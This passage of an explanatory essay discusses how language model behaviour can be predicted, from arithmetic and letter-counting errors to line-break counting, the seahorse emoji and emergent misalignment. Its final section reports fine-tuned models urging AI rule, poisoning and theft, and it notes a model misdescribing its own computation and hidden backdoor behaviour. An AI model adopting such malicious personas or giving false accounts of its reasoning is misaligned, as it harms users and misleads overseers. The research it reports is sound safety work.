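Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 46 percent were 10 too low and 28 percent were 10 too high. The mechanism, unlike arithmetic, explains why 85 would be a more common wrong answer to 36 + 59 than 94, since 85 has the right last digit and only its size is off.

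When GPT-J added two numbers, its logits rose and fell with a period of ten, so the numbers 10 above and below the right answer also had high logits. The logits were higher for smaller numbers, which explains why the model was more often too low than too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark had first suspected that GPT-J was failing to carry, but answers that were 10 too low weren't especially common when the last digits added up to ten or more, as they would have been if it were.

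GPT-J reads and writes each of these numbers as a single token. Models that write one digit per token make different mistakes, because they have to commit to the first digit of the answer before they write the rest. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers and found that most wrong digits were off by one. They explain this with a quantity they call the carry potential:

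$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, $r_2$ the sum in the column after that, and so on. Rounding $\Phi$ down gives the correct carry. For the first digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so $\Phi = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51$ and the carry is 1. If we change 136 to 186, $\Phi$ becomes 2.01 and the carry is 2. A model that slightly underestimates $\Phi$ still gets the right carry in the first sum, but in the second it will carry 1 instead of 2 and begin its answer with 6, when the correct sum is 701.

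If the model's estimate of $\Phi$ has normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of a wrong carry is

$$P(\text{error}) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the part of $\Phi$ after the decimal point and $Q(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. Wen and colleagues estimated $\sigma$ at about 0.05, and the curve explained 80 percent of the variation in error rates. With that noise, the chance of an error is 42 percent at 2.01 and practically zero at 1.51. They fitted the noise on ten-digit numbers, so three-digit sums are probably much safer, but the second sum should still be riskier than the first.

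Wen and colleagues tested this account by pushing the model's activity in the direction that separates one carry from the next. Digits near a threshold flipped with a smaller push than the others, which supports the account. Probes could often read the right digit even when the model wrote a wrong one. A correction method based on probes fixed 30 percent of the wrong digits and raised accuracy from 86.3 to 89.6 percent. Accuracy reached 96 percent when the researchers supplied the true carry and took only the column sum from a probe, so the carry was the main weakness.

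Anyone can calculate the carry potential by hand from the numbers being added, without the internal measurements that help predict errors on capitals. It shows in advance which digits the model is at risk of getting wrong.

Some of these predictions don't require access to the model's internals. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked commercial models to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. In most errors, the model either got the carry wrong where a column added up to 9 or 10, or shifted one of the numbers sideways. These two mistakes accounted for 88 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 63 percent of GPT-5's and 92 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

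About a fifth of all columns add up to 9 or 10. If a model gets each such column wrong with probability $p$, independently, it gets $n$ of them right with probability $(1-p)^n$. A 75-digit sum typically has 15 such columns, so a 2 percent error rate per column leaves a 74 percent chance of getting them all right. This formula fitted Gemma 3 27B especially well.

The sideways shifts seem related to tokens. GPT-5's tokenizer cuts a number into groups of three digits from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. GPT-5 was more accurate when a number's length was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter group at the end. Shifts by Claude Opus 4.1 were most often three digits long and Gemini's were most often one digit, which matches the size of each model's tokens. However, models with one-digit tokens made more of these mistakes overall, so longer tokens may have benefits as well as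 harms. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

### The method the model describes

When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They also traced its answer in that conversation and found the same features as before, with no sign of the method it had described.

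Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, but had to learn to add without such guidance. If so, the two skills developed separately, and nothing in training required the model's explanation to match its method.

The model's explanation is therefore also an output that we can explain using world knowledge. People usually say that they carry the 1 when they describe how they add, and anyone who went to school could have predicted that Claude would say so too. They would not need to know about the two paths, and knowing about them would not have suggested this prediction.

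This shows that a model can describe a correct and plausible method that it didn't use, although one question to one model doesn't show that models always misdescribe their own computation. Relying on such a description could lead to wrong predictions. Someone who thought that GPT-J used the school method would expect more of its answers to be 10 too low when there is a 1 to carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for this pattern and didn't find it.

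### Written working and code

A model's explanation or working can affect its answer only if the model writes it before the answer. If the model writes out the column addition first, it can take each carry from its own text.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on this step. The researchers supplied column-by-column working and changed only the carry into one column. They also compared the probabilities the model assigned to 15 and 14 for a column with 6 + 8 and a carry of 1, where 14 is the sum without the carry.

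When a model works this way, the school method describes its written steps fairly well, and someone who knows the method can predict most of the text. Features like those in Claude may still produce the one-digit sums within each step.

Writing out the steps can also make a model's errors more regular. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), a simple formula relating accuracy to the length of the numbers fitted the results for Gemini Flash and DeepSeek but failed completely for Gemini Pro. When the researchers told the models to split each number into digits and write out every intermediate result of a fixed procedure, the formula fitted all three. They suspect that Gemini Pro had been choosing different methods for different lengths. If they are right, a mechanism found by studying Gemini Pro on short sums might not have predicted its errors on long ones.

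A model that can run code doesn't have to do the addition itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was the only system Bie and colleagues tested whose accuracy didn't fall substantially on long numbers, because it usually wrote a short Python script. It still made mistakes when it didn't run a script or copied the result incorrectly. We can predict its answer by adding the numbers ourselves, but to predict a failure we need to know whether it will run a script and how reliably it copies a long string of digits.

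## Letters, line breaks and a missing emoji

GPT-5's errors on long sums partly followed the way its tokenizer groups digits. Tokenizers also split up words, and for about two years the best-known chatbot mistake was saying that "strawberry" contains two r's instead of three. Knowing the right answer helps predict a model's reply to 36 + 59 very well, but it gave the wrong prediction here.

### What the model receives instead of "strawberry"

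A model receives "strawberry" as a few token numbers rather than the ten letters a reader sees. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the word into "str", "raw" and "berry". Those pieces contain one r too many, so the real split must be "st", "raw" and "berry" or "str", "aw" and "berry". *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out that other models split the word differently.

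Most developers build the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the two neighboring units that occur together most often in a sample of text. "Berry" becomes one unit because it is common. Its token number doesn't show how it is spelled, and the vector that the number selects contains only the spelling information that training has put there. To answer the question, the model must have learned that this token contains two r's, perhaps from texts that spell words out, and must then add the r from another piece.

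This explains why the question is hard, but not why the usual wrong answer was "two". The double r may be the reason. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) describes a test set made up entirely of words with adjacent identical letters, chosen because its designers expected models to make more mistakes when a tokenizer merges such letters into one unit. The wrong answer could also come from how people write. Someone who asks whether "strawberry" has one r or two usually wants to know how to spell the end of it, and "two" is the right answer to that. Neither idea would explain mistakes on words in general, and *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* reports that GPT-4o made many when asked to count the r's in 7,790 English words.

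### How much the tokens explain

If the tokenizer causes these mistakes, we might expect the way it cuts a particular word to affect the answer. Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, tested this on seven models from 2023 and 2024, using strings of 4 to 10 characters. The models had to answer with a number only, so they couldn't spell the word out first. The accuracies in percent were:

| Task | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
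|---|---|---|
| Count one letter | 77.3 | 89.5 |
| Count the different letters | 48.0 | 65.5 |
| Find a letter's first position | 43.6 | 64.7 |
| Find a letter's last position | 32.4 | 63.1 |

The famous question belongs to the easiest of the four tasks. On that task, the number of tokens in a word was barely correlated with whether the answer was right (−0.05 on average). The correlations were stronger for the true count (−0.31) and the length of the word (−0.21). A correlation of 0.31 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in correctness, and one of 0.05 for about a quarter of one percent. Different models also failed on different words.

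Tokens mattered more when the models had to locate a letter. For GPT-4o, the best predictor of a mistake was the length of the token containing the letter, with correlations of about −0.25. This makes sense because a model may learn which letters a token contains without learning their order.

The counting result shows that knowing how a tokenizer splits a word is little help in predicting whether a model will miscount the word's letters. It doesn't show that tokenization is harmless, because all seven models read tokens. The study compares words cut into many pieces with words cut into few, and doesn't measure how well the same models would count if they read single letters.

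### A count that doesn't reach the answer

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, examined the internals of small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They gave the models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and recorded the most probable next token. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would be right 33 percent of the time, and the models did little better. Qwen and Gemma answered "1" to nearly every prompt, while Llama gave each of the three numbers almost equally often.

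Yet the correct count was present inside the models. The researchers trained probes on the activity at the last token of each word and tested them on new words. In most layers, the probes recovered the right count more than 80 percent of the time, even when the model answered wrongly. The probes were somewhat less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

To see where the right answer was lost, Datta and colleagues used the *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. The lens takes the output matrix $W_U$, which normally turns only the last block's vector into logits, and applies it to the vector $h_\ell$ at an earlier layer $\ell$:

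$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

Here norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output matrix. The result lists the tokens the model would rank highest if it stopped at that layer. This can work because all the blocks add to the same residual stream.

In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap between the chosen wrong answer and the right one widened mainly in the last two layers. The final attention heads added about 9 percentage points to the gap, and the final feed-forward layer added about 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, the final feed-forward layer caused nearly all of the widening. Datta and colleagues conclude that these parts suppress a correct answer that the model has already computed.

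That goes further than the evidence. The probes don't show that the model uses the count. The lens results cover only prompts that the model got wrong, so the wrong answer had to score higher than the right one by the end. They show where it began to do so. A better test of suppression would be to switch off the responsible parts and see whether the model then gives the right number. In a related experiment, the researchers copied activity from one prompt into another and found a head in Qwen's last layer that worked against the right answer, though its effect was modest.

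In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) call the lens useful but often brittle, and train a separate translation for each layer instead. J-Lens, a newer alternative, seemed to beat other methods at most layers in *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, until the testers noticed that its top guesses were all generic filler words.

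None of this is needed just to predict what Qwen will say. Someone who had asked it about a dozen words would guess that it will answer "1" every time, and would usually be right. Qwen plausibly answers "1" so often because a letter that occurs in an English word usually occurs there only once.

### A tokenizer older than the transformer

One of the 2023 replies to Nardo had already noted that the tokenizer is older than the transformer. Researchers adopted byte-pair encoding for machine translation in 2016, a year before the first transformer. On this view, the "strawberry" example doesn't count as a success for people who study the architecture, because it depends on the tokenizer.

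The objection is right about attention, since no one could have predicted the mistake from the attention formula. A transformer has to learn the spelling of its tokens separately only because it reads tokens rather than single characters, and a different kind of network that read the same tokens would have to do so too.

The tokenizer isn't part of the world that the model learned about. No fact about strawberries or English spelling would lead us to expect the answer "two" when a model is asked how many r's are in "strawberry". Mechanism-level explanation succeeds here, because someone who knows that the model reads "berry" as one unit can at least see why it might answer wrongly.

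The architecture also helps explain why developers still use tokens. Attention compares each position with all earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. An average token in Claude's vocabulary has about 4.5 characters. If the model read characters instead, the same text would take about 4.5 times as many positions and 20 times as many comparisons.

If Datta and colleagues are right, the tokenizer isn't the main cause of the wrong answers. The models they studied recovered the count from the tokens, then lost it in the last layers. Someone who knew only how tokenizers and transformers work in general would miss this, because it depends on the trained weights.

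### The question becomes famous

By November 2025, ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 answered the strawberry question correctly when asked directly. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that slight variations could still make such models fail. Gemini, for example, failed when the word was misspelled with an extra r and followed by a distracting parenthesis. The paper also presents evidence from January 2026 that developers had trained models on the question itself.

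If they had, a model may answer "three" because thousands of people have discussed this word, rather than because it counted the letters correctly. It would then also answer "three" for a misspelled version with four r's. This resembles the case of Tom Cruise's mother, where the study of a failure produced the text that removed it.

Those examples are a year old, and developers have since replaced the models. A model that spells out s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y before answering makes each letter a separate unit of its input, and one that runs code can count the letters with a single command. Uzan and Pinter mention both remedies.

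### Eight characters left

Language models count characters much better when they decide where to end a line. Many emails, court rulings and source code files have a maximum line width, so to predict the next token in them, a model has to know when the next word won't fit. Unlike a person, who can see the right-hand margin, the model has to work out where it is from a list of tokens whose lengths aren't given.

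In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the line breaks correctly with high probability at every width.

In the paper's main example, lines have at most 50 characters. The current line has 42, which leaves room for 8. The next word is "aluminum", which takes 10 characters with the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model outputs a line break instead.

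It is hard to find a better explanation for this output than the world-level one. The text keeps its lines under 50 characters, and the next word would make this line too long. A reader can predict the line break by counting characters, without knowing anything about Claude.

This task is also easier than counting r's in that the model needs only the length of each token, not its spelling. Text of this kind is common in the training data, so the model has many examples to learn from.

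### Counting on a curve

The count starts in the embeddings, which contain information about each token's length. Several attention heads in the first layer estimate how far the line has run. One of them attends to the last line break for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. While it attends to the line break, it contributes an estimate of roughly 16 characters, or four tokens of four characters each. Other heads switch at different points, and all of them correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. The summed output of five such heads tracks the true count closely, and heads in the second layer refine it.

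When the researchers averaged the model's activity for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a twisting curve that needs about six dimensions. Mathematicians call a curve or surface of this type a *manifold*. Ten features cover the curve in overlapping stretches, including one for counts of about 35 to 55 and another for about 45 to 65. A straight-line probe explains 98.5 percent of the variation in the count, but it would be misleading to say that the model stores the count as a single number that grows along a straight line.

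The curve resembles the helix that GPT-J uses for numbers, and it is useful for a similar reason. Attention compares vectors by multiplying them. If the model stored the current count $i$ and the line width $k$ as plain numbers, their product $i \times k$ would rise steadily as the line got longer, and nothing special would happen near the limit. Now suppose it places each count on a circle, at the point $(\cos \omega i, \sin \omega i)$, and the line width at $(\cos \omega k, \sin \omega k)$, where $\omega$ sets the spacing. An attention head can rotate the first point forward by $\varepsilon$ steps before comparing the two, which gives

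$$\cos\big(\omega\,(k - i - \varepsilon)\big).$$

The head responds most strongly when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters are left on the line. With $\varepsilon = 8$ and a width of 50, that is character 42. The same head works for all other widths.

The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate it in this way. One such head isn't enough, because a response with a single peak is equally high at some pairs of values on either side of it. For example, the response of one head they studied doesn't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. The model combines several heads whose responses peak at different numbers of remaining characters, and together they separate all the cases.

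In later layers, the model compares the space left on the line with the length of the word it is about to write. It represents the two in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, a simple classifier based on this boundary ranked a place with a line break above a place without one 91 percent of the time. In the aluminum example, a feature for saying "aluminum" and a feature for the approaching limit together activated a third feature that favors a line break.

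To check the account, the researchers replaced the activity for 42 characters with the activity for other counts, and the model's prediction about the line break changed. When they deleted the six dimensions that hold the count, the model's predictions got much worse where a line break came next and hardly changed elsewhere.

Some of the mechanism is still unknown, such as how the model computes a single line width when earlier lines differ in length. Gurnee and colleagues say they made no progress at first with probes and interventions alone, because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent separately. They needed the features to work out what to look for.

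### An illusion made from two characters

An explanation of a correct line break could have been fitted to a result that was already known. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tried to use the mechanism to design an input that would mislead the model, much as the arrowheads in the Müller-Lyer illusion make one of two equal lines look longer.

They first examined the counting heads on other kinds of text. In git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a program, some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attended to "@@" instead. A diff uses "@@" to mark off a header, so a model may do better by starting its count there. The researchers predicted that "@@" would also draw these heads' attention away from the previous line break in ordinary prose, where it has no meaning.

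They inserted "@@" into the aluminum text without changing the length of the line. Before the change, the model had given the line break a probability of 0.79. Afterward, the heads attended partly to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the line break properly.

To test whether any odd pair of characters would have the same effect, the researchers tried 180 different pairs in the same places. Most made the line break somewhat less probable but left it as the most likely token. A few reduced its probability much more, and nearly all of these were related to code or used as separators, such as ">>", "}}" and "||". Pairs that diverted more of the counting heads' attention tended to disrupt the prediction more.

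The illusion also occurred when the researchers asked the model directly to compare the lengths of two lines. When the text after "@@" was longer than the other line, the model chose the other line as shorter. So it seems to have measured the marked line from "@@" onwards, as it would in a diff.

This result supports the mechanism-level explanation better than anything in the arithmetic studies. Someone who knew only how lines are wrapped would have wrongly predicted that two meaningless characters make no difference. The researchers named a specific input in advance and got the failure they expected. But they didn't predict the size of the effect, and they found the other harmful pairs by trying them.

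World knowledge still played a part. The heads pointed to "@@", but understanding why a model would learn to count from there requires familiarity with git. A programmer who knew that Claude counts characters, and wondered which habits from code might interfere, could conceivably have thought of "@@" without examining the model's internals, but would also have had many other candidates to try.

### The emoji that people remember

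In 2025, people noticed that chatbots gave long, erratic answers when asked for the seahorse emoji. GPT-5 said that the emoji existed, produced the wrong animal, apologized and produced another, and it could keep repeating this for a long time. heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes strings of horses, unicorns and sea creatures.

There is no seahorse emoji. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has never included one, and a proposal to add one failed in 2018. Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026) found none in the early emoji sets of Japanese phone companies either. The only known example is a small picture in a 1988 Toshiba word processor, where it replaces the dragon in the zodiac. Very few people who remember a seahorse emoji can have seen it.

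Many people on Reddit and TikTok say they remember a seahorse emoji, though none has existed. Such a shared false memory is called the Mandela effect. Theia Vogel, an independent researcher, studied the models' behavior in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025). *LLMs and the seahorse emoji*, on duncan.dev, quotes a passage in which Vogel suggests two reasons why models say the emoji exists. They may have learned it from people who think so, or models and people may have independently made the same reasonable guess because Unicode has so many other sea animals.

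Both are world-level explanations, even though the emoji doesn't exist. One appeals to what people write, and the other to the pattern of existing emoji, which includes a dolphin, an octopus, a squid, a lobster and a shrimp. To distinguish between them, researchers could ask models about other missing emoji that would fit the pattern but that nobody claims to remember. If models affirm those just as readily, the false memories aren't needed to explain the answer.

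The invented details can be precise. In Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji*, a page where several models answer the same question, GPT-5 gives the emoji's Unicode number as U+1F99F and its year as 2018. That number belongs to the mosquito emoji, which did arrive in 2018.

### From "seahorse" to a fish

Unlike the model, a person who shares the false memory looks for the emoji on their keyboard, fails to find it and concludes that they were wrong. To explain why a model outputs a fish, we need to know how it produces an emoji.

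Vogel used the logit lens and found, according to Spicker's *The Model Has No Seahorse* (2026), that the late layers contain something like "seahorse" combined with "emoji". This step is sensible because, as a commenter on Hacker News explains, combining "horse" with "emoji" would lead to the horse emoji. The lens needs access to a model's weights, so it can't show directly that GPT-5 does the same.

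The output matrix then compares this vector with the vector for each token in the vocabulary. Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes an explanation, credited there to Brian Huang, that the closest match is a fish. A toy example with three numbers shows how this works. Let them stand for how horse-like, sea-like and emoji-like something is, and suppose the model has built the vector $h = (1, 2, 2)$. The score of each token is its dot product with $h$:

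| Token | Vector | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish emoji | (0, 2, 2) | 8 | 84% |
| Horse emoji | (2, 0, 2) | 6 | 11% |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 2, 0) | 5 | 4% |

A seahorse emoji with the vector (1, 2, 2) would have scored 9 and taken 70 percent of the probability. Without it, the fish is easily the most probable. The softmax function makes the probabilities add up to one whatever the scores are, and no output means "no match", so the result doesn't show that the best candidate was missing.

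The calculation simplifies how emoji work, because many of them take more than one token. Most current tokenizers can represent any Unicode character as a series of bytes, the numbers computers use to store text. The unicorn, squid, lobster and mosquito emoji are each four bytes long and differ only in the last byte. A model can therefore produce the first three bytes correctly before the last one determines which animal appears.

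A model without a token for an emoji could still write it byte by byte if the emoji had a Unicode code point. A seahorse emoji has no code point, so no sequence of bytes the model could write would be right. The problem is therefore not the gap in the vocabulary that Spicker's account blames.

Spicker also argues that the model's knowledge of the world is correct and that more factual training wouldn't help. This can't be right, since the model is wrong about which emoji exist. heise found that Gemini and Meta AI answered without difficulty that there was no seahorse emoji, and that both had information about Vogel's post. They had no seahorse emoji to output either, but they avoided the problem because they didn't start to produce one.

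### Why the model keeps correcting itself

Once the model has written a fish emoji, the emoji becomes part of its input. The model then has to continue a text with a fish where a seahorse should be. People who notice such a mistake write something like "oops" or "wait", so the model does too. World knowledge, in this case how people correct themselves, explains the apology.

The fish, however, is just as consistent with a slip as with a missing emoji, and people try again after a slip. As long as the model continues as if the emoji exists, its next attempt goes through the same output matrix and fails for the same reason. The earlier failures in the text may lead it to produce a different animal each time. It can stop if the failures eventually influence its output more than the false premise does. In another Opper poll, Claude Opus 4.5 voted yes, presented a squid as the seahorse, identified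 it as a squid, and ended by expressing doubt that the emoji existed.

A model that reasons first can go through this before the user sees an answer. In the poll where GPT-5 invented a Unicode number, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 listed the sea creatures in the standard and correctly answered no. A suggestion in the Hacker News discussion is that reinforcement learning might also help, because it trains a model on its own attempts, and the model could learn that trying to write a seahorse emoji always fails. In pretraining, the model only continues other people's text, so it isn't trained on the results of its own attempts.

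Predicting the exchange would have required both kinds of explanation. Someone who knew only the Unicode standard would have expected the answer "no". Someone who also knew about the false memory would have expected "yes", but probably not what came after it. Someone who knew how the output layer works, and assumed that the model would say yes, could have predicted a wrong but related emoji, but not which one, because the substitute differs from model to model.

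Artificial Analysis' *Seahorse* asked models to show the seahorse emoji. By late 2025, several replied that Unicode has none, and one offered a drawing made of punctuation marks instead. Vogel's post and the jokes about it are now in the text that models learn from, so the seahorse is no longer a fair test. A new test would need another nonexistent emoji that models confidently say exists. Finding one takes knowledge of what people expect to see on their keyboards, while the account of the output layer predicts what would happen when a model tried to produce it.

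## Fine-tuning on narrow data and its effects on unrelated answers

In three experiments from 2025, a little fine-tuning changed a model's answers even on subjects that the training data never mentioned. The data were insecure code, outdated bird names, and lists of numbers written by a model with a preference for owls. We can make sense of the first two results by asking what sort of person would write such data, but that question doesn't help explain the third.

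### Insecure code and hostile answers

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw and didn't warn the user about it. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), GPT-4o then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. It wrote that AIs should rule the world when asked for philosophical thoughts, and suggested poisoning a husband when a user complained about him.

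Betley and colleagues named this effect *emergent misalignment*. A model is misaligned when its behavior conflicts with the values its developers intended. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9 percent on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never did. Fine-tuning affected GPT-3.5 Turbo less, and it affected the small GPT-4o mini only when the researchers asked it for code.

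The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes two control experiments that narrow down the cause. In the first, researchers trained a model on the same requests with secure code, and it showed no misalignment. In the second, they kept the insecure code but rewrote the requests so that users asked for it for teaching purposes. That model showed no misalignment either, so the insecure code can't be the whole cause. Models trained on only 500 different examples showed little misalignment, so the amount of data also mattered.

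Other kinds of data besides bad code have this effect. Researchers at Imperial College London fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports, and Quanta Magazine reports that the models gave malicious answers 40 percent of the time.

### Outdated bird names

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds. It then answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were living in the nineteenth century. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites as an example the model's answer that the United States has 38 states, which was true only from 1876 to 1889.

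Later work shows that other data can produce the same persona in other models. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for small datasets that look ordinary but cause one of eight unexpected behaviors, including answering as if in the nineteenth century. The researchers searched with a model of 1.7 billion parameters, then trained five other models on the datasets they found. Of the datasets that produced the nineteenth-century persona, 85 percent raised its rate in all five. Across the whole collection of datasets, the rates of the unexpected behaviors were often modest, and some datasets lost their effect when the researchers repeated the training.

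### What sort of author would write this?

Someone who uses nineteenth-century bird names probably lives in the nineteenth century, and someone who hides security flaws in other people's programs is probably unpleasant in other ways too. Marks, Lindsey and Olah at Anthropic generalized this reasoning into a theory they call the *persona selection model*. According to the theory, pretraining teaches a language model to imitate many characters, real and fictional, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Training the model to give a certain reply to a prompt should therefore make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would reply that way.

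We can write the idea as Bayes' rule. If $C$ is a character and the training data consist of prompts $x_i$ with replies $y_i$, then

$$P(C \mid \text{data}) \propto P(C)\prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, C).$$

Suppose only three characters are possible. Before fine-tuning, a helpful programmer has a probability of 99.89 percent, a generally malicious one 0.1 percent, and one who is malicious only when writing code 0.01 percent. The helpful programmer writes flawed code one time in ten by accident, and the other two write it nine times in ten on purpose. After ten flawed replies, the helpful programmer's probability falls below one in a million. The probability of the generally malicious programmer rises to 91 percent and that of the narrowly malicious one to 9 percent, because both write flawed code equally often and the generally malicious one was ten times as likely before fine-tuning.

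Owain Evans, a co-author of all three 2025 papers, argued similarly in an interview with Qureshi (2026). He said that a character who sabotages Python code but is otherwise kind and honest would be very strange, and that pretraining data contain few people like that. A generally bad character is more probable and fits the training examples equally well. Evans added that his team doesn't have a full explanation.

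The calculation also accounts for the control with teaching requests. If the user asks for flawed code, all three programmers will supply it, so the replies are no evidence about character and the probabilities don't change. Developers now use this deliberately in a method called inoculation prompting. They rewrite training prompts to ask for the unwanted behavior, which keeps the behavior from spreading to other subjects.

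However, the formula predicts much faster change than training actually produces. Ten examples are enough to settle the matter in the calculation, but 500 had little effect on real models, and after 6,000, GPT-4o still gave non-malicious answers to four out of five of the selected questions. Marks and colleagues themselves think it is somewhat too strong to treat fine-tuning as nothing more than updating on evidence.

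A bigger difficulty is choosing the character. Careless programmers also write insecure code, without malice. If a careless programmer had been the most probable author of the 6,000 replies, the theory would have predicted a sloppy but friendly assistant. To identify the most probable author, we would need the probabilities the model assigns to each character, and asking what sort of person would write the data gives us only our own estimates.

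In another experiment that Evans described to Qureshi, his team fine-tuned a model on recipes that were normal unless they contained fish or seafood, in which case they included something harmful. When asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when the question specified the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. The theory can accommodate this, since a generally malicious cook would have tampered with the meat dishes too. But a character who is malicious only about the sea is at least as strange as one who is malicious only about Python, and few people would have expected the harmful answers to be limited to maritime topics.

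Marks and colleagues rely mostly on other people's studies, but they also report their own test. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip decides between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. In one version, heads meant a puzzle about dice and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Over 50 versions, the pretrained model behind it typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. So training the Assistant also changed how the model continued the user's message. This is evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which later training changes only the Assistant character.

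### Features for villains

If fine-tuning selects a character, the model should contain a trace of that character. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for one in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They repeated the experiment with insecure code and extended it to eight other domains, including health, law and car maintenance. For each domain they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, and they tested the fine-tuned models on 44 unrelated prompts. In every domain, training on wrong answers caused misalignment and training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o fine-tuned on wrong advice about cars listed robbing a bank first.

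They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a model's internal activity into features, to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. Of 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen in the most relevant way and intervened on each. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made such answers rarer. Its activity also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

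Several of the other strong features concerned sarcasm, which makes sense for a model trained on absurdly bad advice. In some cases, a character was named explicitly in a model's written reasoning. The term "bad boy persona" appeared in the reasoning of a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini that had no safety training, after reinforcement learning that rewarded insecure code.

The toxic persona feature could also give an early warning of misalignment. When only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, the feature was already clearly more active, although the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared once 25 percent of the health examples or 75 percent of the code examples were bad. But Wang and colleagues found the feature by studying models they already knew were misaligned, so the result doesn't show that they could have spotted an unknown problem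 this way.

The evidence that the characters come from pretraining is also slightly circular. Wang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on pretraining text, so it was bound to describe GPT-4o in terms of patterns found there. Two studies from 2026 help with this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes extracting the relevant directions before any misaligned model existed and comparing them with random directions. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues identified persona features in four open models, searched a million web documents for related text, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening single features made as many as 62 percent of an aligned model's answers misaligned.

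The effect is easy to reverse, at least on these tests. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, and its rate of misaligned answers dropped to 0.1 percent. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. But Evans's team found that models can look aligned after such treatment and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the original training data.

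These studies combine the two kinds of explanation. The features are part of the mechanism, but researchers understand them by reading the stories and quotations that activate them. Someone who knew nothing about transformers could have identified the villain, but could not have measured the feature's activation at 5 percent.

### Who predicted it?

Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment by accident. They were testing whether models could describe themselves, and the model trained on insecure code rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at 40. They started asking it ordinary questions only after it gave these ratings.

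Before the results of fine-tuning on insecure code were published, AI safety researchers rated how surprising various possible results would be. They rated the actual results as highly surprising, particularly the admiration for Hitler and the hostility towards people. This counts against the character explanation as a method of prediction, because specialists could have applied it to insecure code in advance. Marks and colleagues trace the idea that language models simulate characters back to at least 2022.

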